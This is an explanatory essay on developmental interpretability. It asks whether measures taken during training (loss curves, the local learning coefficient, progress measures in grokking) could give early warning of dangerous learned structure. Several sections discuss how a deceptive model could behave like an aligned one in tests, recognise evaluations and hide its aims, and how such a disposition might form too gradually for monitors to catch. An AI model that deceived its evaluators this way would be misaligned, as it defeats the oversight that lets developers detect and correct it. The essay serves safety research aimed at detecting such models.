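# Can developmental interpretability give early warning of dangerous learned structure?

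## What is measured during training, and what counts as a warning

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal structure forms during training. Most interpretability researchers study what the parts of a finished model do, while developmental researchers examine saved copies from throughout training to find out when those parts appeared and in what order. Some proponents think this could be useful for safety. A model can acquire a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, or a dangerous disposition, such as a tendency to mislead the people who test it. If the structure behind either one forms before the behaviour shows, a developer who monitored that structure would have a warning during training and could stop or change the run.

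Whether anyone can do this in practice depends on what can be measured during training and how strictly "warning" is defined.

### Training runs, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its parameters start out random. At each training step, a program feeds the model a small batch of text, calculates how badly the model predicted it, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that would have improved the predictions. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over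 many tokens. The loss is zero if the model always gives the correct token a probability of one, and about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) if that probability is always one half.

Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The spacing of these checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can time a change. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) could follow Pythia-1B, an openly released language model, through 154 checkpoints. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had only 15 for their large models, and they warned that with so few, two changes happening at the same time is weaker evidence of a link.

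The easiest thing to watch is the loss curve, which plots loss against training time, because every developer already has it. But it averages over everything the model is learning at once. Olsson and colleagues remark that the arrival of arithmetic, for example, would be microscopic on it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the aggregate loss the crudest instrument for finding sudden changes, and add that a smooth stretch is no evidence that nothing happened. They report one explanation for the smoothness. A model may learn each of many skills abruptly, but the skills matter for different shares of the training text, so the many small drops in loss add up to a gentle slope.

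### Circuits, and the induction head as an example

Seeing more than the average requires looking inside the model. These language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring information forward from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

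Researchers test claims about a circuit in two ways, and the difference matters for any warning system. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier or other simple fitted map, to read a property from the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. The other is to intervene on a component by changing its output, for instance to zero, and record how the model's predictions change. Researchers conclude that the network uses the component if the predictions change as expected. Ji and colleagues relied on interventions to establish their circuit because trained networks can carry information that a probe can read but the network never uses.

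The best-studied circuit in language models ends in an induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the circuit raises the probability of B when A appears again. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model with induction heads tends to continue with "sat on the mat". The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position holding B also records that A came before it. When A appears again, the head in the later layer attends to the position with that record and copies B into the prediction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because B and the second A start with no information in common, so an attention head could not match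 them.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must make that token more likely. Using random tokens ensures that the model isn't recalling a phrase from its training data. In small attention-only models, removing these heads at test time took away almost all of the model's ability to benefit from earlier text. The study's evidence for large models is weaker and mostly correlational.

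### Three senses of "transition"

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in a narrow window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, in every model they examined with more than one layer. In the same window, the models became much better at using context. They measured this as the difference between the loss on the 50th token of a passage and the loss on the 500th, which grew from under 0.15 nats before the window to about 0.4 afterwards. The loss curve also has a small bump there. In the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, the models got better at finishing the name "Dursleys" once it had already occurred, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times it appeared earlier.

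The word "transition" generally covers three different things. In this case, it seems adequate for several changes because they happen together.

A behavioural transition is a comparatively fast change in what a model does, as measured by a test of its outputs. Part of the sharpness can come from the test. For example, if a model's chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right climbs steadily from 70 to 90 per cent, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from about 3 to about 35 per cent. A test that counts only fully correct answers will show a leap. Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of metric explains some reported leaps but not all, because others show up in continuous measures and in the model's internals.

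A transition in mechanism is a change in the circuits that produce a behaviour. It need not happen at the same time as a change in behaviour, or as abruptly. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became induction-like, and their combined contributions produced a sharp change in the model's overall performance. The hope for early warning is that a circuit will form before the behaviour it produces, leaving time to detect it.

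The remaining sense comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Bayesian statistics gives every possible setting of the parameters a probability in the light of the data, and the whole distribution is the posterior. As the number of data points n grows, the posterior can jump from one region of parameter space to another. The theory describes each region by a quantity, the free energy, which is approximately

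nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how tightly the data pin the parameters down there. Most of the probability sits in the region with the lowest free energy. With little data a loosely constrained region wins even if it fits worse. With more data the term nL takes over, and the better fit wins.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked this out for a tiny network that squeezes six inputs through two hidden units. Its weights settle into the corners of regular polygons. For the pentagon λ is 7 and the loss is 0.0687; for the hexagon λ is 8.5 and the loss is 0.0482. At n = 100 the hexagon's better fit is worth about 2 units of free energy and its extra complexity costs about 7, so between these two shapes the posterior prefers the pentagon. At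 n = 10,000 the fit is worth about 205 and the complexity costs about 14, and the preference has flipped. (Both sums leave out smaller terms.)

This argument doesn't cover ordinary training with SGD, which follows one path through parameter space and never computes a posterior. Chen and colleagues found that when they trained the same network with SGD, its loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. They hypothesize that a Bayesian transition underlies each drop. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to small transformers, but still describes the general connection between Bayesian transitions and SGD training as something that remains to be understood. So when a paper reports a transition, the reader has to check whether the transition is a drop in loss, a change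 in the estimated λ, or a Bayesian transition.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) has an exact definition in terms of volume. Around a local minimum of the loss, some volume of nearby parameter settings has loss within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ in the simplest case, and with an additional logarithmic factor in others. The exponent λ is the LLC. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure for neural networks. It also interprets λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time one halves an already small tolerance.

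Three tiny examples show how it behaves.

For a model with one parameter u and loss u², the loss stays below ε when u lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). The LLC is the exponent of ε, 1/2, so reducing ε by a factor of 100 shortens the interval by a factor of 10.

If the loss is u⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. The same cut in the tolerance shrinks the interval by a factor of only about 3.2. The valley has a flatter bottom, so the parameter can move farther before the loss exceeds the tolerance.

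With two parameters and the loss (u+v)², an equal decrease in v cancels any increase in u, so the settings with a loss below ε form a strip along the line u = −v. Within a fixed neighbourhood, the strip's area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2, the same as for a single parameter. If the data constrained the two parameters separately, as in u² + v², the LLC would be 1.

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction around a model's d parameters, the model has an LLC of d/2. Each direction that the data leave free lowers the LLC. Neural networks have many such directions, which makes them singular models in the theory's terms and makes their parameter count a poor measure of their complexity. The LLC also depends on the data, because the same parameters can be tightly constrained on one kind of text and loosely constrained on another. Susceptibilities, a related family of measurements,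 use this dependence by recording how a measurement on one part of a network responds to a small change in the data.

No one can compute the volume for a real network, so researchers estimate the LLC from samples. The usual estimate, from Lau and colleagues, is

nβ × (average loss over sampled nearby parameters − loss at the checkpoint),

where n is the number of data points and β is a setting, by default 1/log n, that softens the influence of the data. To draw the nearby parameters, a procedure known as stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps, each combining the gradient of the loss on a random batch, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and some random noise. The settings that it passes through, often after a discarded opening stretch, are the sample.

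The formula agrees with the definition on the small examples. For a loss of u² and a negligible pull, the sampled values of u follow a bell curve, and the average of u² is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The same calculation for a loss of u⁴ gives 1/4.

The mathematics defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training may not be at one. Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator anyway, and report stable values as long as the pull towards the checkpoint is strong enough. Ji and colleagues report problems at the size of Pythia-1B. There the standard pull let the sampler move each weight by several times its own magnitude, which changed the model's predictions, so the sample no longer described the checkpoint. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the sampler's starting assumptions.

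The estimates also take time. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which offers a different measure of local volume, notes that such samplers need many passes through the data to settle. Hoogland and colleagues spent around 200 hours on one GPU to estimate the LLC across the checkpoints of a model with about three million parameters. They later used fewer sampling chains and got a run down to about two hours on a TPU, another kind of AI chip.

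### Fisher information, the simpler rival

The Fisher information matrix is a more familiar measure, and it captures only curvature. When the parameters change by a small amount, the difference between the model's new and old predictions grows with the square of the change, faster in some directions than in others. The matrix records how fast it grows in each direction. It can be computed from the first derivatives of the model's predictions, without random sampling around the checkpoint.

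When the loss is a parabola in every constrained direction, the LLC is half the number of directions with positive curvature, so the two measures give partly the same information. They differ in other cases, as the small examples show.

| Loss near the minimum | Room at tolerance ε | LLC | Curvature at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² | length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100u² | length 0.2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 200 |
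| u⁴ | length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| (u+v)² | area proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 4 in one direction, 0 in the other |
| u² + v² | area πε | 1 | 2 in every direction |

Making the valley a hundred times steeper multiplies the curvature by a hundred but leaves the LLC unchanged. Curvature also can't distinguish a u⁴ direction, which the model uses, from a direction it doesn't use at all, because it is zero in both. In principle, then, the LLC contains information that the Fisher information lacks, but that information may or may not matter in a trained network. Ji and colleagues point out that near a trained network any LLC estimate is a function of the Fisher information plus corrections, so one has to compute both to find out whether the LLC, which takes more compute, has added anything.

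### Lead time, misses and false alarms

A bend in a training curve is not enough to count as a warning, even if it comes at an interesting moment. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint on small transformers, sets out definitions that would apply to any signal.

An event is the first moment at which the model's behaviour crosses a fixed threshold. In Howe's language-model runs, the model had to predict repeated material better by at least 2 nats on two evaluations in a row. The threshold must be absolute. Howe had earlier used half of each run's own maximum, but a single outlier late in training broke that rule. A forecaster uses only the record up to the present and may raise one alarm per run. The lead time is the time of the event minus the time of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,500 for an event at step 6,500 has a lead of 1,000 steps. An alarm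 after the event gets no credit. A miss is an event with no alarm before it, and a false alarm is an alarm in a run where the event never happens. The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free runs with an alarm.

Weather forecasters score their forecasts in much the same way. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) counts hits, misses and false alarms, and reports the share of storms that were forecast and the share of forecast storms that occurred. The second figure is a share of alarms, whereas Howe's false-alarm rate is a share of quiet cases, so the two can differ widely when the event is rare.

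Howe also insists on reporting lead time next to any measure of accuracy, because correlations alone would not have shown a large difference between two rules in the experiments. Across 30 training runs, a rule based on the loss curve ranked the runs by when the ability would arrive just as well as a rule based on an internal precursor, a structure that forms before the ability it supports. But the typical lead of the loss rule was 50 steps, against 975 for the precursor rule, so the loss rule was detecting the event as it happened.

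### Four questions for any signal

Given these definitions, we can ask four questions about a proposed warning signal. Did it appear before the behaviour? Did it add information that easier measurements didn't provide? Did it show what structure had formed? Could anyone have acted on it?

A signal comes before a behaviour if it appears before the best available behavioural evaluation (a test that judges the model by its outputs) would have detected that behaviour. A coarse or infrequent test makes any internal signal look early. It also matters whether researchers chose the signal before or after seeing the outcome. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, meaning that researchers analyse the finished mechanism, derive a measurement from it, and apply that measurement to earlier saved checkpoints. A developer can't do this in the middle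 of a training run, because the mechanism hasn't finished forming. Prospective evidence, in which the prediction is recorded before anyone sees the outcome, is much stronger, but there is little of it.

Measurements that need less compute than the LLC include the loss curve, the Fisher information, probes, and scores that target a single ability. One such score, the context score of Olsson and colleagues, is the difference between two losses, and it shows the change in the induction window far more clearly than the overall loss does. An LLC curve that bends in the same place confirms the change, but a developer who already had the score would learn little from it.

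A signal can pass both of these tests without showing the developer what has changed in the model. The LLC is one number for a whole network or one component, and it moves when the parameters become more or less constrained, whatever the reason. Hoogland and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method needs no prior idea of the mechanism, but they grant that someone must then interpret the change. This is a serious gap for safety because most changes during training are benign. The formation of induction heads, for example, is a large reorganisation of the model, but no developer would want to halt a run over it. Even if it tracked the geometry accurately, an alarm that went off at every reorganisation would be useless as a warning of danger.

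To act on a warning, a developer needs a plan and enough lead time, meaning hours or days left after computing the signal and deciding what it means. Barez and colleagues sketch such a plan as a loop. The developer chooses a quantity to monitor at each checkpoint and sets in advance its acceptable range and the response if it leaves that range. If it does, the developer intervenes, for example by filtering the training data or by going back to an earlier checkpoint and resuming under changed conditions, and then tests whether the unwanted ability has gone and stays away as training continues. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps of this loop, but according to the survey no published system runs all of it at scale.

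## The 2023 proposal to catch dangerous structure as it forms

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed a research programme aimed at early warning. They published it on the forum LessWrong in July, after a summit on singular learning theory and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. They acknowledge that others, including Naomi Saphra, had already urged people to study models throughout training. They added the idea of organising that study around phase transitions as defined in singular learning theory.

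Their safety argument comes down to four premises:

1. Enough of the important structure in a network forms in transitions, as opposed to building up gradually.
2. Transitions leave traces that researchers can measure, such as a change in the learning coefficient.
3. Researchers can locate each change in a subset of the weights and work out what has formed there.
4. Developers can then intervene to prevent a dangerous structure from forming, or stop the run.

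The proposal presents premise 1 as a working hypothesis. Its examples include the formation of induction heads and how the game-playing program AlphaZero acquired chess knowledge.

The proposal's argument for premise 2 draws on statistical physics. At a second-order phase transition, such as iron becoming magnetic as it cools, some measurable quantities diverge and order appears across the whole material. Such divergences would make transitions easy to spot. However, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes the Bayesian jump from one solution to another as a first-order transition, like water freezing. A first-order transition can happen without the same build-up beforehand, so the analogy gives less reason to expect a warning than it first seems to.

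Premise 3 depends on universality, the idea that similar structures form in different networks. If this is true, researchers can learn to recognise a structure in one network and look for it in the next. Otherwise, they would have to interpret each new structure from scratch while the run continued. Premise 4 has the least support, because the authors name intervening and aborting as possibilities but give no procedure for either.

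The programme has a modest aim and an ideal one. The modest aim is to detect when the structure changes, find the weights involved, and relate the change to the rest of the network, so that evaluators and interpretability researchers know when and where to look. A signal could help with this even if it came somewhat late and didn't show that the change was dangerous. For example, an evaluator who knew that a few attention heads had reorganised between two checkpoints could test the later one more thoroughly. The ideal aim is to prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities, such as deceptiveness, from forming. For that, someone would have to recognise deceptiveness when it was only partly formed, early enough to intervene.

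### Why a warning during training might beat a test afterwards

Hoogland and colleagues point out that in program verification, the field of proving software correct, checking inputs and outputs is generally not enough. Deception makes the problem worse. Hoogland explains that a deceptive model and an aligned one can behave identically in training and differ only once people are using them. A behavioural test that resembles training can't tell the two apart.

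This is a reason to look inside the model, but researchers could still do that after training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, argues for looking earlier. He compares analysing a finished model to an autopsy, which can only explain a death after the fact. Monitoring during training might let developers find the precursors of unsafe behaviour and change how the model learns.

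Another, more specific reason applies to deception. To pass its tests, a deceptive model has to recognise that it is being tested, predict what the testers want to see, and keep its own aim out of its answers. If the aim forms before these abilities do, the model will go through a period when it is misaligned but can't yet hide it. Ordinary tests could catch it then, and evaluators could use an internal signal to decide when to run them.

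But a language model could easily acquire all the abilities it needs for deception before later training gives it a goal it has reason to hide. Predicting human text rewards a model for representing liars, the people they fool, and what each of them knows. If the abilities came first, there would be no early stage of clumsy deception in which to catch the model.

In a comment on the proposal, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that its authors had understated their case. While a model is changing slowly, he wrote, anyone watching can see where its behaviour is heading and has time to react. He argued that transitions matter most for safety because this extrapolation fails there.

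This is plausible for a capability that shows up in test scores, but less convincing for a disposition that the model assembles gradually from benign parts. Suppose a model learns to track what its reader believes, to recognise test questions, and to predict how a grader will score an answer. Each skill is useful for harmless work. Each might also arrive in its own transition, in which case every alarm would correctly identify something harmless. The model would become deceptive only when it began to use these skills together for a certain purpose, and training could strengthen that combination gradually over thousands of steps. Premise 1 would then hold for each skill but not for the disposition. Wentworth's reassurance about slow change would also fail, because the behaviour people were watching would look fine throughout.

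The parts might still combine abruptly. Neither head in an induction circuit can continue a repeated sequence alone, yet the combined ability appears in a narrow window of training. If deception formed the same way, there would be a transition to detect, although it might be a small one among many.

### Four ways the programme could fail

Hoogland and colleagues list four ways in which they could turn out to be wrong.

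Transitions may be too infrequent for a monitor to rely on. Induction heads may form in a transition while almost everything else develops gradually, with no abrupt change to detect. The authors never claimed that all of a network's knowledge and computation emerges in transitions. In discussions of the programme, they accepted that some dangerous capabilities may not, and said that the abrupt ones were the place to start because nobody can anticipate them. So even if a monitor gave no warning during a whole training run, the run might not be safe.

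Transitions may happen almost constantly somewhere in the weights, with no effective way to pick out the dangerous ones. Size is a poor guide to danger, so ranking transitions by size would help little, even though the largest should be the easiest to detect. The formation of induction heads is a large but benign change, and a change in a model's aims might involve few weights.

A typical transition may involve most of the model, in which case researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network every time. The proposal argues that there is substantial evidence against this. It cites experiments in which networks performed very well even though training could move the parameters in only a few directions, and others in which researchers deleted many of the weights with little loss. The first kind of evidence is weaker than it looks, because moving the parameters in a single direction can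 change every weight slightly. Deleting weights tests more directly whether a structure sits in a small part of the network.

Finally, the structures may be too isolated, so that researchers can understand each one but can't combine them into an account of the finished model. This would be a particular problem for dispositions like the one above, where the danger comes from how harmless parts work together.

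In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, counted the proposal among the most interesting programmes in the field but raised two further reservations. She was not convinced that transitions should be the central object of study, because singular learning theory might explain how networks generalise to new inputs whether or not they learn in transitions. Her second reservation was the gap between the Bayesian theory and SGD, and she suggested extending the theory to SGD or to another procedure that computers can carry out.

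The 2023 proposal acknowledged the gap between Bayesian transitions and training transitions. It compared a training run to a single particle, and physics has no phase transitions of single particles. It argued that the two kinds of transition should still be related, because the shape of the loss landscape governs both the Bayesian posterior and the path of SGD. This common cause makes it reasonable to expect some correspondence, but it doesn't determine the timing, which an alarm must get right to be useful. A Bayesian transition happens at a certain number of data points, and a training transition happens at a certain step.

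Mikhail Samin asked in the comments whether researchers could see the conditions for a transition before it happened. Daniel Murfet, one of the four authors, replied that training and test performance lag behind transitions. In toy models the learning coefficient had indicated that a transition was under way earlier than performance did, but he didn't know whether this was early enough to catch structure as it started to form. He guessed that the information needed to understand the structure is present at the transition. If so, developers can't expect notice of the transition, and their lead time is the interval between the transition and the behaviour.

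### Are sudden abilities an effect of the metric?

The proposal was urgent partly because of reports of "emergent abilities", which larger language models have but small ones lack, and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

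They start from the observation that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, roughly as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which also changes smoothly. If an answer is L tokens long and the tokens are independent, the probability of getting all of it right is p^L, which produces the kind of leap described earlier for ten-digit answers. A small test exaggerates the leap. When p is 0.2, a model gets a five-digit sum (with one token per digit) entirely right about 0.03 per cent of the time, so a test with 100 questions will almost certainly give it a score of zero. The average number of wrong digits, by contrast, falls steadily as p rises, from 4 when p is 0.2 to 0.25 when p is 0.95.

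Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family of models. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two metrics accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the correct option is the model's top choice.

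This result is about outputs across models of different sizes. It doesn't show that structure forms gradually inside one model during training, so it doesn't refute premise 1. But it does make warnings based on a model's internals less necessary. If the probability of a correct answer rises steadily long before the model can do a task, a developer can forecast the ability from outputs alone. To do this, the developer must already have the task in mind and know the right answer. This is possible for chemistry questions but not for a disposition to deceive, which has no set of right answers.

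Several groups have since found abrupt or delayed learning that the choice of metric doesn't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training, testing them on 12 sets of questions after roughly every 43 billion tokens. On eight sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two broad examinations and two collections of maths word problems), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained on the examinations when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option, a continuous metric.

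The flat stretch was therefore real on those tests, but scores then rose gradually. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the three models also lay on the same curve. A developer who had seen the threshold in a smaller model trained on the same data could have used the ordinary loss curve to predict when a larger model would start to improve.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives a better reason to monitor individual runs. It compares models trained on addition that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets their starting weights and other chance elements of training. When the models were tested on longer numbers than those in training, their results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure (the largest loss on any single token of the answer). A developer can't use an average over past runs to predict which cluster the current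 run will join.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jump at the same time during training. This suggests that the model has reorganised internally, but researchers would have to intervene on its components to confirm it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

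### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

A smooth loss curve can be consistent with premise 1 because, as mentioned earlier, many small drops can add up to a gentle slope. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) develop this explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. In their model, the network first learns the units that are useful most often.

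If the k-th most common unit matters for a share of the data proportional to k^−(α+1), and each unit lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, then the average loss after n units is approximately

a + C·n^(−α),

where a is the loss with everything learned and C is a constant. This is a power law, the same smooth shape that researchers see when they plot the loss of real models against their size. Every step in it is a jump, but the later ones are too small to see.

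Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. It mixes 500 puzzles, and in each one the model must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits in a 100-bit string is odd or even. They set α = 0.4, so the most common puzzle makes up about 35 per cent of the examples, the tenth about 1.4 per cent, and the hundredth about 0.05 per cent. During training, the loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped. Because the drops came at different times, the overall loss declined smoothly.

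By the same arithmetic, a developer shouldn't expect the loss curve to reveal a rare dangerous skill. If the skill matters for one token in 100,000 and lowers the loss by 2 nats on each of those tokens, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.00002 nats.

It is much less certain whether real language models learn this way. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia models of different sizes and found some tokens whose loss fell sharply at one size, but most improved at several sizes. They could explain this if most tokens depend on several units. But they admit that a smooth underlying process may be a simpler explanation, and they call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest. Some of the sharp drops might also have been noise, since there was only one training run per size. The smooth total loss can't show whether learning is discrete, because other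 models of learning also produce power laws. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gets one from a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned in sequence.

The account also gives the early-warning argument only limited support. If a language model learns thousands of units in thousands of small jumps, premise 1 holds, but transitions are then too frequent for the programme, and the developer needs a way to find the one jump that matters.

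### From detecting transitions to choosing data

The programme's stated aims have broadened since 2023. By March 2024 its researchers were writing about developmental stages. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied Hoogland and Wang's study of small transformers, presents loss geometry as a way to discover these stages without tailoring the method to a particular model or dataset. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an interview from November 2024, Hoogland said that Murfet and his students concentrated on theory, while Timaeus, which Hoogland directs, worked on applications and on scaling the tools up to frontier models.

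In February 2025 Timaeus restated its goal as understanding how training data gives rise to a model's behaviour. It now wanted to link patterns in the data, the shape of the loss landscape, the path of training, and the algorithms in the finished model. It called the interpretability side "reading" and the alignment side "writing", meaning the use of training data to shape what a model learns. Development remained central, but Timaeus noted that researchers could also use singular learning theory to interpret a model without studying its development. Its planned applications included a way to tell whether a model had passed a test by memorising or by generalising, which is useful for safety but doesn't give early warning of dangerous structure.

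Timaeus also said that it had scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters and resolved its main concerns about tractability, because a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements. But consistent measurements can still be uninformative, as Ji and colleagues' later trouble with Pythia-1B shows.

By September 2025, Hoogland was describing alignment as a matter of choosing the right data. He still proposed to study transitions because, he argued, there are far fewer of them than structures in the finished network. He also still used Bayesian learning as a stand-in for SGD, and acknowledged that this leaves a gap.

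The original aim remains. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, part of an outside survey of alignment research, still describes the field's goal as catching deceptiveness or misaligned values as early as possible. The monitoring loop that Barez and colleagues sketched in 2026 is a more detailed version of premise 4. Better control over data would reduce the need for early warning, since a developer could try to keep the dangerous structure from forming. But the developer would still need to check during the run that the data was having the intended effect.

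## Grokking: hidden progress before a sudden jump in test accuracy

Grokking is a long delay between memorising and generalising. A small network learns to answer every example in its training set but still gets most other examples wrong. Thousands of steps later, it quickly learns to answer those correctly too. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic. Grokking is close to an ideal test case for early warning because the ability arrives abruptly, the loss and accuracy curves show almost no sign of it beforehand, and the task is simple enough for researchers to work out exactly what the network has learned.

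The standard task is addition modulo a prime P, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by P. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch, a full pass over the data. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so penalises solutions that need large weights. The network had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

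### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns addition into rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/P, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and represents that angle by its cosine and sine.

Take P = 7 and the sum 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 modulo 7. With k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The network combines the coordinates using the school identities

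cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The result is (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 2.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and this result. The correct answer, 2, gets 1.00. Its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.62, while 0 and 4 get −0.22, and 5 and 6 get −0.90. A second frequency makes the choice clearer. With k = 2, the neighbours get −0.22, while 5 and 6 get 0.62. When the network adds the two sets of scores, the correct answer has 2.00 and the best wrong answers have 0.40. At P = 113, a single frequency would give the best wrong answer 0.998, so the network needs several. The main network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

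Interventions on the outputs confirmed this account. The loss rose substantially when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies, and it fell by 70 per cent when they kept only those five. Four more networks that differed only in their random seed used the same algorithm with different frequencies.

### Two measures of hidden progress

Nanda and colleagues turned these interventions into two progress measures, numbers that rise or fall steadily while the mechanism forms. To compute either one, they first use a two-dimensional Fourier transform to write the network's output scores as a sum of waves in a and b.

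The restricted loss is computed from only the constant term and the waves that depend on a + b at the five key frequencies. A low value means that the circuit can already do the task without the rest of the network. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed. Removing them raises the loss only a little while the network relies on memory, because the memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, but raises it more once the network relies on the circuit.

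Nanda and colleagues used the two measures to divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network therefore built most of its circuit over about 8,000 epochs in which ordinary test scores barely changed. They stayed flat because the memorising components still produced noise on unseen pairs, which masked the circuit's output. The circuit does the same job with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually removed the memorised solution. The sudden change in behaviour came during this removal, after the network had learned to add.

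This is strong evidence that a mechanism can form gradually and well before the behaviour it supports appears. The measures also gave no false alarm in a run without weight decay, where the network never generalised and its excluded loss never rose.

The sum of the squared weights is a much simpler measure that also changed during circuit formation. It fell smoothly in that phase, then sharply during clean-up. Any developer can compute it without knowing about Fourier transforms. But it shows only that the weights are shrinking, while the restricted loss shows that the model has formed a particular way of adding and how well it works.

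### Why the mechanism had to come first

Computing either measure requires knowing which frequencies to keep or remove. Nanda and colleagues read these frequencies from the finished network, so both measures are retrospective.

They also describe a version that avoids part of this problem, in which a researcher computes the excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and takes the largest. It doesn't require knowing which frequencies a new run will settle on, so the researcher could use it during training. But the researcher must already know that networks solve this task with rotations, and someone had to reverse-engineer a finished network to discover that.

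To do the same for a dangerous ability, researchers would need to obtain a model that already has it, work out the mechanism, and watch for that mechanism in later runs. They could perhaps start with a small model, or one deliberately trained to be dangerous. The approach would then rely on universality, as the 2023 proposal does. Nanda and colleagues think it relatively plausible that partial explanations from small models could guide measurements in larger ones, but they stress that their own analysis took a lot of manual work on a single task. Such a monitor would also miss any danger that nobody had thought of.

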